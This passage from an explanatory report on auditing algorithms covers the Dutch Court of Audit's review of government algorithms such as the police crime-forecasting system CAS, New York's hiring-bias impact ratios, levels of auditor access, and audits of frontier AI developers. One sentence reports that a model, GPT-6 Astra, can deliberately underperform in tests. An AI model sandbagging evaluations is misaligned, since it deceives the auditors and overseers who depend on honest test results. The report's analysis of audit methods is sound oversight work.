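- Can it explain the algorithm, and has it weighed explainability against performance?
- How does it compare inputs with outputs to make sure that processing is correct and complete?
- Does the data contain unwanted bias?

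The Court asked the organisation to explain how it had limited each risk and to prove this with documents. It also interviewed staff and inspected most of the models. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a safeguard was ineffective, the remaining risk was high unless the context or another measure reduced it. One high risk on an important point was enough to fail the audit.

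| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence agency | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Passed |
| Fines agency | Matches number plates to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits information office | Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed |
| Enterprise agency | Assesses risk in applications for COVID-19 support | Failed, mainly on IT management |
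| Benefits department | Helps assess applications for rent allowance | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several points |
| Migration department | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | Failed on several points |
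| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several points |

The Court deliberately chose algorithms that it thought likely to cause trouble, so the two-thirds failure rate cannot be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms. An algorithm could also fail the audit without having made wrong decisions. The three organisations with weak IT management could not show that only the right staff could access or change the algorithm. An organisation without that assurance cannot be certain that the version it documented is the one making its decisions.

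The Algemene Rekenkamer also noticed that organisations processing large numbers of cases often relied on error messages and took their absence as proof that the algorithm worked. The lost page of Ana's CV shows why this assumption is dangerous.

### Passport photographs and crime forecasts

The National Office for Identity Data had hired a supplier to build and run its photo-checking algorithm. Their contract had no clear terms on the algorithm, so the Office could not find out which features of a photograph the software used or check whether it still worked. The Office had also not carried out a data protection impact assessment, the study of privacy risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

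The Court warned that the software might reject photographs of people of some nationalities more often than those of others. It could not say whether this happened, because its evidence came from documents, interviews and what it observed during the interviews. Testing the software would have been a direct way to find out. If an auditor submitted 500 acceptable photographs from each of two groups, and the software rejected 10 from one group and 30 from the other, the rejection rates would be 2 and 6 per cent, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The auditor could find the gap without seeing the model, but would not learn what caused it.

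The police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) learned from past data to forecast crime by area. The police had not checked it for bias or assessed its effects on privacy, and they had collected data on nationality that the calculations did not use. The Court's main concern was that past data can reflect where the police looked for crime. If officers patrol one district more heavily, they record more offences there, so the system forecasts more crime there and officers are sent back.

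This risk depends on where the data comes from. In answers to parliament published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi* (2026), the justice minister said CAS used crime reports from citizens and businesses and, until 2022, neighbourhood statistics. Using reports from residents rather than patrols weakens the feedback loop but does not remove bias. If two districts each have 100 burglaries, and residents report 80 in one and 50 in the other, the first looks 60 per cent more dangerous.

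Some of the organisations rejected the Court's conclusions, and the Court called the replies from the police and the migration department worrying. At the government's request, privacy and IT officials reviewed the six algorithms that had failed the audit and considered the risks sufficiently controlled for the time being. According to the entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* in the government's public Algorithm Register, CAS stayed in use until December 2025. That was three and a half years after the audit and ten years after the police introduced it.

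The minister said that the system's exact benefit was unclear and that fixing its shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth. He also said the police had received no indication of actual discrimination. This is weak reassurance, because a resident who sees more patrols in her street cannot tell whether they were sent because of a forecast.

### Dutch audits since 2022

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covers 433 AI systems that 70 organisations reported using or having used, 167 of them still experimental. The public register listed only 5 per cent of the 433. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether performance met expectations, in some cases because they had never set a goal, which leaves an auditor little basis for requesting monitoring results.

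The organisations had weighed risks against benefits for fewer than half of the systems, and the Court saw an incentive to classify systems as low-risk. The organisations supplied all these figures themselves, so any system they forgot or chose not to call AI is missing.

In 2026 the Court audited the police again and examined iTrechter, an algorithm that works with profiles. It told parliament that the police justified the profiles' characteristics with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but had taken no measures against indirect discrimination (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). The police had again carried out no data protection impact assessment, and for about half of the profiles examined, they had not explicitly shown that the personal data was necessary. They also could not always demonstrate that iTrechter was secure,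 because some of the software was outdated, and they planned to replace it.

The police had improved in one respect, because a public prosecutor now reviewed the reasons for each profile. But two of the gaps the Court had found in CAS were present in another police algorithm four years later. An audit office can publish its findings and follow them up, but it depends on ministers and parliament to make changes.

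In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors criticised the Dutch probation service for using faulty algorithms to estimate how likely offenders were to reoffend, as reported in Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm.

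The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most successful group

Suppose the software passes 30 of 60 men and 20 of 50 women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. If one fewer woman passed, the ratio would be 0.76, and if one more passed, it would be 0.84, so chance can determine whether a small employer's ratio is above or below 0.80. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

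If the software gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose five of ten men and five of ten women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top four applicants, three men and one woman. The published ratio is 1.00, but the women are a third as likely as the men to get an interview.

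Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same software.

| Employer | Men passed | Women passed | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0.50 |
| B | 15 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is perfect, although each employer's software strongly favours one sex.

Even an accurate ratio for a single employer would not have helped Ana. If the converter loses pages from men's and women's CVs equally often, it harms both groups and leaves the ratio at 1.00. If it mostly harms older applicants, the ratio would not show this, because the law does not require a comparison by age. If the ratio does show a gap, an auditor cannot tell from it whether the cause is the model, the converter or a real difference in experience. To find out, the auditor would need the logs, or would have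 to send the same CV through the software with one detail changed.

### Employers that publish nothing

Few employers seem to publish a ratio. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, which employers largely decide for themselves. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law or exempt from it.

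New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement of the city's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted in 100 Percent Bronx's *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process* (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit.

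The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But better reviews of published audits would not cover employers that publish none. To check those employers, the department would have to ask companies or their software suppliers directly. The city has a similar gap in what it knows about its own software because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, as City & State (2026) noted in an article on another state audit.

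### Degrees of access

An auditor's findings depend on what she may see. The table applies four kinds of access to the software that refused Ana.

| Access | Possible finding | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | A CV scores 41, but 70 if its second page is pasted onto the first | The cause, and how many real applicants it affected |
| Logs | The converter failed on 25 applications last month | Events that the system did not record |
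| Documentation and staff | The provider knew of the fault in March and postponed the repair | Faults that nobody noticed or wrote down |
| Model internals | The software estimates each applicant's age, although the score ignores it | How recruiters use the scores |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system (black-box access), because queries provide evidence about the system itself rather than its paperwork. By that standard, the Dutch audit lacked the minimum access. The paper adds that query results are certain to match the system's behavior in practice, but this holds only if the auditor reaches the same version that customers use and the system treats her like any other user. GPT-6 Astra can deliberately underperform in tests, which is a reason not to assume the second condition is met.

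Auditors also need many queries to find rare faults. If an auditor submits 1,000 realistic CVs and sees no error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. (With 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3/n for n queries.) At that rate, a system that handles 3,000 applications a month would make errors affecting about nine people each month.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. With white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal calculations, auditors can search systematically for inputs that make it fail instead of guessing at them. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a dangerous ability is hidden rather than absent. Access to documentation, data and the developer's own test results, which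 the paper calls outside-the-box access, helps them decide where to look. The paper also calls for auditors to state what access they had, because finding no serious faults in a week of queries is much weaker evidence of safety than finding none after inspecting the model.

These two positions are compatible because a minimum may not be sufficient. The Dutch case suggests that more access to the model is not always the most urgent need. The auditors read the contract for the photo software and found that terms were missing, which testing the software would not have revealed.

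Auditors sometimes cannot compare groups because the evidence does not exist. For example, privacy law may prevent an organisation from recording its clients' ethnic origin. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, studied a tool for this situation with the Dutch education agency. Such a tool groups people using the available data and can identify clusters with unusual results. Someone still has to find out who is in those clusters and whether the difference is justified.

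### Objections from developers

Developers worry most about their models' weights, since a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can study a model without taking a copy of the weights, for example through an interface that returns only internal calculations, or in a secured room on the developer's premises. METR worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, which shows that on-site work is feasible. The risk of theft is a good reason to restrict copies of the weights, but hardly a good reason to withhold a test plan or a list of known faults.

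Confidentiality is a broader objection, because logs contain personal data and documentation contains trade secrets. A public auditor can read both under a duty of secrecy and publish only her conclusions, much as European authorities examine credit agencies' secret formulas. The public then has to trust her judgment, which is easier if the company she audits neither pays her nor edits her report.

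Cost matters more for small companies. A small supplier of hiring software could hardly afford an analysis as large as METR's. But querying such software costs little, and a regulator can reserve deeper inspections for systems that could do serious harm, as the Dutch Court did when it chose nine algorithms to audit. A public body can also secure access when it buys a system. The Court advised ministries to agree on an algorithm's goals and monitoring at that point, because a supplier has less reason to cooperate afterwards.

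### Audits of frontier AI developers

Lawmakers are beginning to extend audits to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire an auditor. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require audits of frontier developers.

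How much such audits reveal will depend on the evidence auditors can obtain. Reading documents and interviewing staff lets an auditor check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, but not whether the plan works. For example, an auditor who read only OpenAI's notes on the 27 June alert might have concluded that monitoring was working properly.

Who selects the records also matters. In both the OpenAI and Cruise cases, the company itself selected them at first. An auditor with legal powers could draw her own sample, but only from records that still exist. If a law requires a yearly audit but lets developers delete their agents' logs after six months, she won't be able to examine half the year's logs.
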